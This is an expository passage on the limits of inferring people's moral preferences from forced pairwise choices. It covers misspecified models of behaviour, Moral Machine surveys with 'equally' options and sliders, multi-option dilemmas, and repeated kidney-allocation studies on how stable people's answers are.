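Skalse and Abate prove similar results for two parameters of the planner. One is the discount rate, which is how much less people value a reward because it comes later. Suppose somebody values tomorrow's money at 90% of today's, so they are indifferent between 90 euros now and 100 euros tomorrow. A model that assumes 91% predicts a slight preference for waiting, so it can only fit the indifference by inferring a small dislike of the later option that the person doesn't have. However close the assumed rate is to the true one, the error in the inferred preferences can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5.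 The same holds for a slightly wrong assumption about where actions lead. But an error in $\beta$ does no harm on this scale as long as $\beta$ is positive, because it changes the strength of the inferred preferences and not their order.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate suggest that considering a smaller set of rewards might avoid some of them, provided the set still includes the true reward. The results about discounting and consequences also concern behaviour over time, such as a viewing history. Neither parameter affects a single forced choice between two described outcomes.

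Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too can construct a person who behaves almost as the model assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. To do this, they alter the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the program happens to observe. They consider this unlikely in practice and look for conditions that rule it out.

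Their main condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the weights change, with a curvature of at least some positive number $c$. Hong and colleagues give the intuition with ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

$$\text{expected squared error in the weights} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model of behaviour}$$

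where the error in the model is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and actual choice probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Halving the error in the model halves the bound, so better psychology would reliably lead to better profiles.

The bound doesn't cover the confounding described earlier. Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of weights fits best, and that assumption fails when youth and fitness always vary together. The curvature $c$ then falls to zero and the bound becomes infinite. They also concede that a simple navigation problem violates their condition.

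Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure error. The squared distance between weights of 0.02 and −0.02 is 0.0016. Hong and colleagues would count this as almost no error, while Skalse and Abate would count it as the maximum error of 1, since the order is reversed. The first measure is more sensible for a results page, because either weight would appear as "no clear preference". The second matters more for a system that searches hard for the highest-scoring option, like the spinning robot arm.

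Experiments support cautious optimism about inferring rewards with an imperfect model of behaviour. Hong and colleagues simulated several biases in small grid worlds and in a game about landing a spacecraft, and also derived a bias from real people's play. They found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate cite similar work by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors but that these shrink as the model improves. However, people know what a good landing looks like, whereas nobody has a true reward for a moral dilemma against which to check the inferred one.

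### What the person noticed

A planner also includes assumptions about what the person took into account. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

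Freedman and colleagues use "choice set" to mean the options a person chooses among. They simulated people and robots in grid worlds and gave them different choice sets. The median mistake about the choice set didn't hurt the robot's performance, because it didn't change what the robot did. If the person's best option is in both choice sets, mistakes in one direction cancel out those in the other on average, provided they are equally common.

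The worst losses came when each side considered options that the other did not, and only the robot considered the best one. In the extreme case, the person picks what the robot believes was their worst option, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. In one quite natural mistake of this kind, the robot assumed that the simulated person had rejected a route that avoided all the lava but did not end at the goal square. The person had considered only routes that ended there, so the robot learned badly wrong weights.

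A forced choice largely removes this problem by showing both options, but people may still not notice every attribute of them. Suppose someone pays attention $a_k$, between 0 and 1, to attribute $k$. If attention scales each attribute's influence, $a_k\theta_k$ replaces $\theta_k$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the choices depend only on these products. Someone who cares a lot about pregnancy ($\theta = 2$) but pays it little attention ($a = 0.1$) chooses exactly like someone who pays full attention and cares very little ($\theta = 0.2$). If the first person never notices who is pregnant, the product is zero, as it is for someone who notices but is indifferent. Balanced dilemmas don't help, because the ambiguity arises within a single attribute.

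Choice data can sometimes distinguish a person who often overlooks an attribute from one who gives it little weight, if we assume that people guess when they overlook it. Suppose someone with a weight of 2.2 notices the attribute half the time and otherwise guesses. They will choose the better option 70% of the time when the difference is one unit, and 75% when it is three. Someone who always notices the attribute and also chooses correctly 70% of the time at one unit should reach 93% at three. But this test works only if larger differences are no easier to notice, which is doubtful. It also can't help if the person never notices the attribute.

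A woman may see a weight of zero for pregnancy and object that she does care, when she never saw the symbol for it. She would be right, and the model would still correctly predict her choices in similar dilemmas. Pointing out the symbol and asking again would be a better test than asking whether the profile is right. Some robots already ask people directly about features they seem to have neglected. But drawing attention to an attribute may suggest that it ought to matter.

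### Priorities that concern a whole rule

The models described so far assume that people can judge each case separately. But some values concern how cases relate to one another. For example, someone may want a hospital to share organs fairly between two regions, which can't be judged from any single patient's case. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyze mathematically how forced choices affect such values.

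In this model, a decision rule $F$ assigns an output to every possible case, for example which of two patients gets a kidney. A priority is an ordering of entire rules from better to worse, represented by a utility $u_j(F)$. "Save as many people as possible" is one priority, and "treat people alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic" is another. Each person has several priorities, with weights $\omega_j$ that add up to 1.

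A forced choice asks about one case $x$ and two outputs, $y$ and $y'$. To find out which output a priority favours, Flanigan and Si change the rule's output in that case only and leave the rest of the rule alone:

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'})$$

If this difference is the same whatever the rule does elsewhere, the priority is perfectly separable. If the rest of the rule can reverse its sign, the priority is inseparable. It is perfectly inseparable if it favours $y$ under exactly half of all rules and $y'$ under the other half, always by the same amount. Flanigan and Si prove that using the Bradley–Terry model or its relatives amounts to assuming that every priority is perfectly separable and that nobody is ever undecided.

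In their main example, a rule has to hand out two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to either of two people. Call them a relative and a stranger. Suppose the woman choosing gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. She would then value the possible rules like this:

| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to the relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
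| Both goods to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A survey now asks her who should get the first good. Equality favours, by 1, whichever person won't get the second good. The survey doesn't tell her who that is, and if she averages over the two possibilities, equality cancels out. Family favours the relative by 0.5 either way, so she leans towards the relative. The same happens when the survey asks about the second good.

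A Bradley–Terry model fits these answers perfectly by treating family as her only priority. It recommends giving both goods to the relative, an outcome she values at 0.10, when another available option is worth 0.95 to her. The more she cares about equality, the closer this recommendation is to the worst available rule.

Her concern for equality does affect her answers slightly, by making them less consistent. With $\beta = 10$, she picks the relative 62% of the time, while someone who cared only about family would do so 99% of the time. But a model with only the family priority and $\beta = 1$ also predicts 62%, so the program attributes the inconsistency to noise. Flanigan and Si prove that no method restricted to such questions can recover the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority, even if its designers suspect that the priority exists.

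Priorities that are merely inseparable may show up in a person's answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose someone wants the first of two groups to get 55% of the goods and the second to get 45%. With two goods to hand out, the best result is one for each group. By Flanigan and Si's measure, giving a good to the first group rather than the second improves the result by 0.6 if the other good goes to the second group, and worsens it by 0.4 if the other good goes to the first. The average is positive, so this person favours the first group in both questions, and the fitted model gives that group both goods.

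Equal treatment can also be perfectly inseparable. The Boing Boing commenter who complained about the Moral Machine, saying that being fat or athletic should not matter, may have been stating a priority of this kind. Giving fitness zero weight would match that person's choices, but also those of someone who has no view on fitness. If a system gave fitness a small weight, only the first person would regard it as a violation.

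These proofs concern small, exactly balanced examples, and no participants answered the questions. Flanigan and Si assume that people weigh up what the rule might do in other cases, but real people may assume that other cases will go the usual way, or ignore them. Research on fairness supports the claim that people care about distribution and consistency, but it doesn't show how often survey data fail to reveal such priorities. The examples do show that a model can fit unlimited data perfectly and still miss what a person cares about most. If the survey had told the woman where the other good was going, or had asked her to compare whole rules, her answers would have revealed what she cared about most.

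### Conflict, indifference and forced answers

Even when every priority is separable, someone may be unable to decide. Flanigan and Si keep separate totals of the evidence for each option, $s^+$ and $s^-$, weighted by the importance of the priorities behind it. The sum, $r = s^+ + s^-$, measures how much is at stake, and the difference, $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$, measures how clearly one option wins. A person is indifferent if $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$. They are in conflict if $r$ reaches that threshold but $|\kappa|$ is smaller than $\tau_\kappa r$, where $\tau_\kappa$ is a second threshold.

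Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. Someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers might have totals of 0.50 and 0.45. The sum is 0.95 and the difference is 0.05, well below the 0.24 needed for a decision, so the person is in conflict. Someone deciding whether a trolley should hit a sandwich or a plastic bag might have totals of 0.05 and 0, and is indifferent. Because the difference is 0.05 in both cases, a Bradley–Terry model predicts the same near-even split and does not distinguish conflict from indifference.

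Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when people in either state have to answer anyway. Each simulated person chose between candidates with five features, and the learning program knew the features but not their weights. It selected informative questions and assumed ordinary Bradley–Terry answers. The simulated people followed that assumption when they could decide, but otherwise used one of three shortcuts. The table shows how much the learned rule lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices:

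| Shortcut when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that is decisive on its own | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Following the top priority exaggerated its weight, and favouring similar candidates moved the weights towards the person's own characteristics. A system could therefore usually make good choices for such a person while showing them a profile they would be right to reject.

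The obvious remedy is to let people report that they are undecided. In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si compared programs that used these reports with two that didn't: one received only forced answers, and the other discarded every question the person couldn't decide. They measured error as the sum of the absolute errors in the five weights, which can be at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program that used the reports to distinguish conflict from indifference had an error below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for the program that received forced answers and 0.34 for the one that discarded undecided questions.

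The forced answers in this comparison followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the gain came from more than avoiding distorted answers. A report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, which narrows the possible weights much more than knowing only which side has more weight, as with a decisive answer. Discarding the undecided cases does badly because it removes these informative questions, and it may never arrive at the right weights. A single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for conflict and indifference. Forced answers did better only when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything.

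These gains are probably larger than a real survey would achieve. The simulated people reported their states accurately apart from some noise, and the program that learned from them used the correct model of how they answered. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may shrink if the program can't choose its questions. In transcripts of interviews about kidney allocation, they found signs of indecision in 18 of 20 participants, though they counted phrases as mild as "I guess".

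Letting people report indecision would not recover the woman's lost concern for equality, because the simulations included only separable priorities. To capture it, Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in words how a rule should behave, turning those descriptions into priorities, and using comparisons only to estimate how much weight each priority gets. They have not tested this on anyone, and it would work only as well as people can state their own priorities.

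## Surveys that forced a choice, and surveys that let people answer "equally"

Some surveys have let people answer "equally" instead of forcing a choice, and this changes the results a great deal. Bigman and Gray asked one group of people whether self-driving cars should save women or men, and 87.7% chose women. A second group could also answer that cars should treat both equally, and 97.9% of them did. A value profile based on the first group's answers would describe most people as favouring women, and most of them would have good reason to object. But the wording of such questions also matters, and the Moral Machine's users gave more mixed responses when they could correct an estimate of their own preferences.

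### How the Moral Machine measured nine preferences

Awad and colleagues designed the Moral Machine to measure nine preferences at once. Each session has thirteen dilemmas, with two each for species, number of lives, age, gender, social status and fitness, and one that is completely random. The other three attributes, which vary throughout, are swerving, legal crossing, and whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians.

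To separate the nine, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each attribute affects choices when a survey varies many of them together. Its main result is the average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that users spared a group when it was the younger one, minus the probability that they spared it when it was the older one, averaged over everything else that varied:

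$$P(\text{spared} \mid \text{younger}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{older}) = 0.49$$

A younger group always faced an older one, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and users spared the younger group about 75% of the time. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects, which range from 0.58 for saving humans over pets to 0.06 for staying on course. The effect of gender was 0.12, so users spared women about 56% of the time.

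Because the site assigned the characters at random, these effects are causal. Replacing men with women made users more likely to spare a group. But an effect on the average user may not reflect a value that every user holds. The 56% could come from every user leaning slightly towards women, or from 12% who always save women and 88% who ignore gender and save them half the time.

The size of an effect also depends on the mix of dilemmas. Awad and colleagues later added dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, even though no user's views would have changed.

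At the end of a session, the site showed users a summary of their choices and compared them with other people's. The average effects draw on 2.3 million people, but each session had only two dilemmas per attribute. A user who ignored gender, age, fitness and status would be equally likely to choose either side in each of those dilemmas, so for each attribute there is a 50% chance that both choices would favor the same group. If the summary relied on these dilemmas alone, this user would have a 15 in 16 chance of seeing at least one seemingly absolute preference.

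### Adding an "equally" answer

Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to two versions of a survey. Both versions replaced the illustrated accidents with eight policy questions, each about a single attribute. One version made people choose, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other also let them answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

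Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate how many would have given both answers. Only 12.3% of the first group did not choose women, and 2.1% of the second group did not choose equality. If the groups were alike, at least 85.6% of people would choose equality when allowed and break the tie by saving women when forced to choose.

The results for age were less lopsided. Paulo and colleagues, citing Bigman and Gray's supplement, report that 96.1% chose children over the elderly when forced to pick one. When equality was also an option, 77.3% chose it and 22.2% chose children.

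Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the third answer was the only one that didn't mention killing. They pointed out that it could have said, just as accurately, that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans. In this second study, the third option was that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, "equal" answers were 16 to 27 percentage points less common than in the first study. They fell from 77.3% to 61.1% for age, but only from 97.9% to 92.6% for gender, and large majorities still wanted cars to ignore fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The two studies also recruited people differently, so the wording may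 not explain the whole drop. The objection considerably weakens the result for age but hardly affects the result for gender.

The reply also argues that Moral Machine users could have expressed a wish for equality by ignoring an attribute. Every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so someone who thought gender irrelevant could decide based on whether the car had to swerve. The results give this some support. Moral Machine users spared women about 56% of the time, whereas 87.7% of Bigman and Gray's forced group chose women when they had no other information to use. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of decisions and the second is a share of people, but it suggests that many people use gender mainly when a question gives them no other basis for choosing.

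Even so, ignoring an attribute is an indirect way to ask for equal treatment, and Flanigan and Si proved that this preference can be undetectable in pairwise data. Awad and colleagues concede that users could not state it explicitly.

In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. 89.9% chose the first car. This question is closer to what a developer needs to know than a choice between two victims, but it bundles several attributes together. A person who wants to protect children but finds discrimination by status repugnant would have to reject the second car, and so would appear to want cars to ignore age.

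### What people mean by "equally"

In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% of participants chose to treat both groups equally when asked about saving more people or fewer. Many probably meant that every life has the same value, which is a reason to save the larger group. Read literally, their answer could also mean that the car should toss a coin between killing one person and killing five, but hardly anyone can have wanted that, since only 0.3% preferred to save fewer people. With the more neutral wording, "equal" answers to this question dropped to 17.9%.

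Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. But impartiality only rules out certain reasons, so a car also needs a rule for what to do, and people may like one impartial rule and dislike another. For example, a car that stays on course and kills a woman in its path has ignored her gender, but it has not given her the same chance of survival as the man in the other lane.

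To test this, they gave 102 people nine questions each. The victims were a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, or a child or an elderly person. The third answer was always a specific impartial rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial rule 89.5% of the time for gender, 73.5% for status and 41.2% for age. They chose staying on course more often (76.1%) than random choice (67.0%) or alternation (61.1%).

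The sample is small, and some people may have chosen to stay on course because they dislike making a car kill anyone, not because they value impartiality. Still, support for equality between men and women barely changes across the three wordings, while support for equality between ages falls from 77.3% to 61.1% to 41.2% as the wording becomes more concrete. An "equally" button is therefore useful for finding out that a forced preference was only a tie-break, but it is a poor way to learn which rule someone would accept instead.

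### Half a million people adjust their sliders

The reply also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself, in which people could correct the model's estimates. After the 13 dilemmas, users who chose to explain their decisions further saw nine sliders, one for each preference. The site set each slider to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on their choices, and the user could then move it. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the midpoint meant that age should not count.

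On this page, 585,531 people moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw it. The table below compares the sliders with the published effects. The third column converts each effect into a share of choices, as above.

| Preference | Average effect | Share of choices | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% | Favours humans |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 76% | Favours more lives |
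| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% | Favours the young |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% | Favours the lawful |
| High over low status | 0.35 | 68% | Equal |
| Fit over large people | 0.16 | 58% | Equal |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% | Equal |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% | Equal |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% | Equal |

Awad and colleagues conclude that the slider answers confirm the four strongest preferences and show that four others are weak. The choices and slider answers differ clearly only on status. Many people would have agreed with the woman who objected to a profile that favoured fit people, since the midpoint was the most common answer for fitness.

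The 99% includes users who made any adjustment, even from a very strong preference to a slightly less strong one, so it is not the share who rejected their profiles. These users had volunteered to explain themselves and were probably readier than most to adjust something. The estimates were also crude enough to need correcting even when they pointed in the right direction.

With nine sliders, 99% of people would also move at least one even if they left each slider alone 60% of the time, assuming each decision was independent. A single slider accounts for nearly the whole figure. The number of people who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so almost everyone who moved anything moved the most-moved slider, while two thirds left the least-moved one where it was. A badly placed starting position, or something about the page that made people touch that slider, seems more likely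 than nearly everyone disagreeing with the estimate of the same preference.

Leaving a slider alone is weak evidence of agreement too. The starting position can act as an anchor: people adjust away from it but stop too soon. Suppose the age slider runs from 0 (save the old) to 100 (save the young), and a user thinks age should not count, which would put the slider at 50. If it starts at 100 and the user moves it only 70% of the way to 50, it ends up at 65. The data would then show a user who favours the young, partly because the model's estimate set the starting position.

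Awad and colleagues also looked separately at the people who had moved each slider, and call this a stronger test because these people actively expressed a preference. It excludes users who never touched the slider, but not those who moved it part of the way. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may also be biased by not wanting to contradict the 13 decisions they have just made. Unlike anchoring, this could happen even if every slider started in the middle.

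Starting the sliders at random positions would make it possible to separate the effect of the starting position from users' opinions. If users who started at 20 ended up lower on average than similar users who started at 80, the difference would measure how much the starting position influenced their answers. The Moral Machine varied whether users saw the survey before or after their results page, but the reply shows all their sliders together. Comparing the two groups would show whether people correct their preferences differently after seeing the summary of their choices.

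### Agreement on average and agreement person by person

The reply compares a whole population's slider settings with the average effects in its choices. That is the right comparison for Awad and colleagues' purpose of telling policymakers what the public wants, but it can't show whether the model described individual users correctly.

Suppose the model estimates that 60 out of 100 people favour the young and 40 ignore age, and the totals are the same after everyone has adjusted their slider. Perhaps nobody disagreed with the estimate. But the totals could also be the same if 40 of the 60 people who were estimated to favour the young moved their sliders to the midpoint, and all 40 who were estimated to ignore age moved theirs towards the young. In that case, 80 people rejected their profile.

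A position can also be the most common without a majority choosing it. If 30% of users put the gender slider at the midpoint and the other 70% chose various positions on the side that favours women, "equal" would be the most common answer even though most users wanted gender to count.

Counting how many people rejected an estimate would require each user's starting and final slider positions. Users reject an estimate in the ordinary sense if they move the slider across the midpoint, which reverses the inferred preference, or from an end to the midpoint, which indicates that they don't think the attribute should count. Users who move it from 90 to 80 accept the preference and slightly adjust its strength.

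### Why the preference for high status disappeared

In the table, law and status both had an average effect of 0.35, so users' choices did not distinguish the two preferences. Users' slider answers confirmed the preference on law but not the one on status. Awad and colleagues interpret the mismatch on status as an implicit bias against people of lower status, and think users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

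That may be right, but the status dilemmas also mixed status with other attributes. They placed homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. There are 24 ways to pair characters from different levels. Only 2 set a homeless person against an executive, while 16 include a criminal, a doctor or a pregnant woman. If the site used these dilemmas to set the status slider, the slider would have started by showing a preference for high status for somebody who saved a pregnant woman instead of a criminal. Moving it back to the middle would then correct the site's mistake, so there would be no bias to explain.

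This can account for some individual corrections but not for the gap in the averages. Awad and colleagues left out all dilemmas with criminals, doctors or pregnant women when they calculated the published effect, and they report that including them gives a similar result. On average, users favoured executives over homeless people, but they may have been responding to something they associated with these labels, such as health or having children to support, which the dilemmas did not state.

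People's stated wish for equality seems fairly reliable. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 84.7% wanted cars to ignore status, and in the 2025 experiment 73.5% supported impartial rules even when the alternative was to save a doctor. Anchoring and a desire for consistency would both have kept the sliders closer to high status, so users moved towards equality despite them. Politeness could have moved answers towards equality, since few people like to declare that an executive's life is worth more. An anonymous website gives people little reason to be polite to others, but they may still want to think well of themselves.

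It is much less clear why the same people favoured executives in the dilemmas. Several kinds of data would help:

- The existing records could show whether users corrected the status slider just as often when their status dilemmas had contained no criminals, doctors or pregnant women. If they did, those characters are not the reason for the corrections.
- New dilemmas could state that the executive and the homeless person have the same age, health and number of children. If the preference for the executive vanished, users had been relying on what they assumed about these people.
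- The same dilemmas could include an "equally" answer. Users who chose it would have been breaking a tie in the forced version. Those who still saved the executive, but wanted cars to ignore status, would be showing a tendency that they don't want a car to copy.

The last group would fit Awad and colleagues' interpretation best. But some of them might think that a public rule should meet a higher standard than a single decision, and they could reach that view through careful thought, without any hidden bias.

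### Dilemmas with four options

An "equally" answer lets people decline to rank two groups. Many everyday dilemmas also have a better solution than either of the two options on offer. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a survey includes such alternatives. They added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations an AI system might face. The first was a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side, and the second was a reframed option, which changes the conflict by bringing in a new principle, person or timescale.

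One group of participants saw two options and another saw all four, with five people judging each dilemma. In the four-option version, the participants' joint choice was an added option in about 61% of the dilemmas. Random picking would have given 50%, because two of the four options were added. The compromise was chosen in about 36% of the dilemmas, above the 25% expected by chance, and the reframed option was chosen in 25%, the same as chance.

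Choi and colleagues then had a language model label the values behind the chosen options. In the film dilemmas, truthfulness and justice each lost nearly four percentage points when people had four options instead of two, and wisdom gained almost six. In the AI dilemmas, protection and justice each lost about four points, while freedom and cooperation gained about as much. So the same population would get a somewhat different value profile from two options than from four. This could happen even if people's values stayed the same. If the labelling model tends to call compromises wise, adding compromises will raise the wisdom score whenever people pick them.

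The experiment had only 31 participants across both versions, and nobody answered both, so it can't show that any individual would have switched from a forced answer to a compromise. Choi and colleagues cite a larger study that comes closer to showing this. Guzmán and colleagues gave 1,745 people dilemmas about war with intermediate options, and 71% chose one at least once.

Compromises matter less for the Moral Machine, because a car with no brakes has few alternatives. They also mattered little in Choi and colleagues' film dilemmas about safety and security, where people seldom chose the added options. They matter more in the ordinary conflicts that companies use to infer values, such as whether to keep a friend's secret. A forced answer there may show which of two bad options someone would settle for, when they would rather do something else.

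Developers also can't safely use language models to estimate how often people would take such a way out. When human writers supplied the added options, 15 language models chose them 41% of the time and people chose them 60% of the time. When GPT-5 wrote them, the models chose them 82% of the time and people 62%. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the models' increase, but people faced the same change of dilemmas and their rate barely changed.

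## Interviews and repeated questions about who should get a kidney

The surveys described so far asked each question once. If a person would answer differently next week, their profile may describe a passing mood, and they may be right to reject it even though it fits their answers. A group of researchers, mostly at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University, has studied this problem using a decision that hospitals face, which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

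### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to make 60 choices about who should get a kidney per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, future working hours and obesity. Six comparisons came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Three had an obvious answer, and three divided opinion.

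Participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the obvious comparisons and 12% to 14% of the time on the divisive ones. At the 14% rate, two answers from the same person to the same comparison will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

Carelessness is a poor explanation for the inconsistent answers. People spent longer on the answers that broke with their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one comparison. A pop-up asked them to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the inconsistency either. In one of the obvious comparisons, the patients differed on all five attributes, and people still answered consistently 99% of the time.

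People changed their answers most often when the two patients were closely matched. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and used the weights to score both patients. On the divisive comparisons, answers were less stable when the gap between the scores was smaller (correlation 0.43). This is slightly circular, because the weights were estimated partly from the repeated choices, so switching between two patients brings the patients' scores closer. But a later study that estimated the weights only from other comparisons found the same pattern.

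The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person will waver on close calls even if their preference weights stay fixed. The person picks the higher-scoring patient 99% of the time when the two scores differ by 4.6, and 86% of the time when they differ by 1.8. The person may also be indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, and pick either patient without changing their approach. But fitting a model requires close calls, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

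### A profile fitted to noise

To see whether the weights stayed fixed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for an imaginary chooser who always ranked patients by longest wait first, then by most dependents, and so on.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Imaginary chooser with one fixed rule, different sessions | 89% |
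| Same person, different sessions | 80% |
| Different people, all sessions combined | 73% |

If the imaginary chooser gives a fair estimate, more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would appear even if that person were perfectly consistent, because 60 choices are too few to estimate the model precisely. The remaining nine points suggest real inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. But the models used to compare different people were fitted to up to ten times as much data, which removes much of the fitting error. The comparison therefore probably understates how much people agree with themselves.

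Someone who rejects a profile based on a single session may be rejecting a result that reflects only how they happened to answer that time. An easy way to check is to fit the model again to answers from a second session. If the weight they dispute disappears, there is no need to decide whether they understand their own motives.

### Noise or a change of mind

Some changes in people's answers should count, because people can reach a better view by thinking again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such changes from noise in a larger study. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons, usually about two days apart. The patients differed on eight attributes, including past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons again appeared twice per session, and people departed from their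 usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Models fitted to a person's sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12 between time and agreement), so some people's priorities may have drifted.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both, and about 100 were stable on only one.

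People with stable answers relied more and more on their most important attribute. This may be because they were tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their early answers represent them better, or because practice clarified what they cared about, in which case their later answers do. Those who were unstable on both measures used many attributes throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

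A neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model mispredicted the doubly unstable group's choices 16 percentage points more often than those of the doubly stable group. Some of this gap was inevitable, since no model can reliably predict a person who answers the same question both ways. But errors in the unstable group also grew with time since the session used for training, for three of the four sessions tested. Constant noise would produce a constant error rate, so the growth, though only a few percentage points, suggests that people's priorities changed or that they answered less carefully as they tired.

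Repeated comparisons can help distinguish noisy answers from a change of mind in an individual. A woman who contradicts herself as often within a session as between sessions is probably answering noisily. If she is consistent within each session but her answers differ between the first and the fifth, she has probably changed her mind.

If she has changed her mind, the model should give her recent answers more weight, but if her answers are just noisy, discounting the old ones throws away useful data and makes her profile less reliable. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over many sessions, don't reveal why an individual changed, and that researchers should also collect people's reasons. Their study lasted little more than a week for most participants, so it can't show how much moral views change over months. But a company that keeps a profile for a year should expect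 some users to reject it because it describes views they no longer hold.

### Reasoning aloud

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Each participant said which attributes should matter, then talked through three comparisons. The first comparison pitted two attributes the participant had called relevant against each other. The other two were divisive comparisons from the repeated-question study.

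Many participants considered only some of the patients' attributes. Some ignored an attribute if the patients differed on it only slightly. One always looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Others gave each patient points, much as a Bradley–Terry model would. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. For example, several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. The weight of an attribute could also depend on the others. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

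A standard model has the wrong form for such people, and more data won't correct it. Suppose a man cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, as some participants did. With everything else equal, he chooses a patient with dependents over one without 88% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin. If he sees every pairing of zero to three dependents equally often, a Bradley–Terry model with one weight per dependent gives it about 0.51:

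| Comparison | What he does | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent against none | Chooses the one 88% of the time | 63% |
| Three dependents against one | Chooses the three 50% of the time | 74% |

His results page would show that he gives priority to patients with more dependents, and he could truthfully answer that he doesn't count children. But deleting the weight would be a mistake, because whether a patient has dependents does matter to him. The model should use a yes-or-no attribute, "has dependents", instead of the number.

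A profile may give the correct weight for a factor but misdescribe why the person cares about it. Participants valued waiting time for at least three reasons: a long wait made the case more urgent, it meant the patient had suffered longer, or it was fair to serve people in order. Some held past drinking against a patient because they saw it as irresponsible, while others used it to predict whether the patient would look after the new kidney. If a profile described the weight on drinking as "you punish people for their mistakes", the second group could reject that description while accepting the weight.

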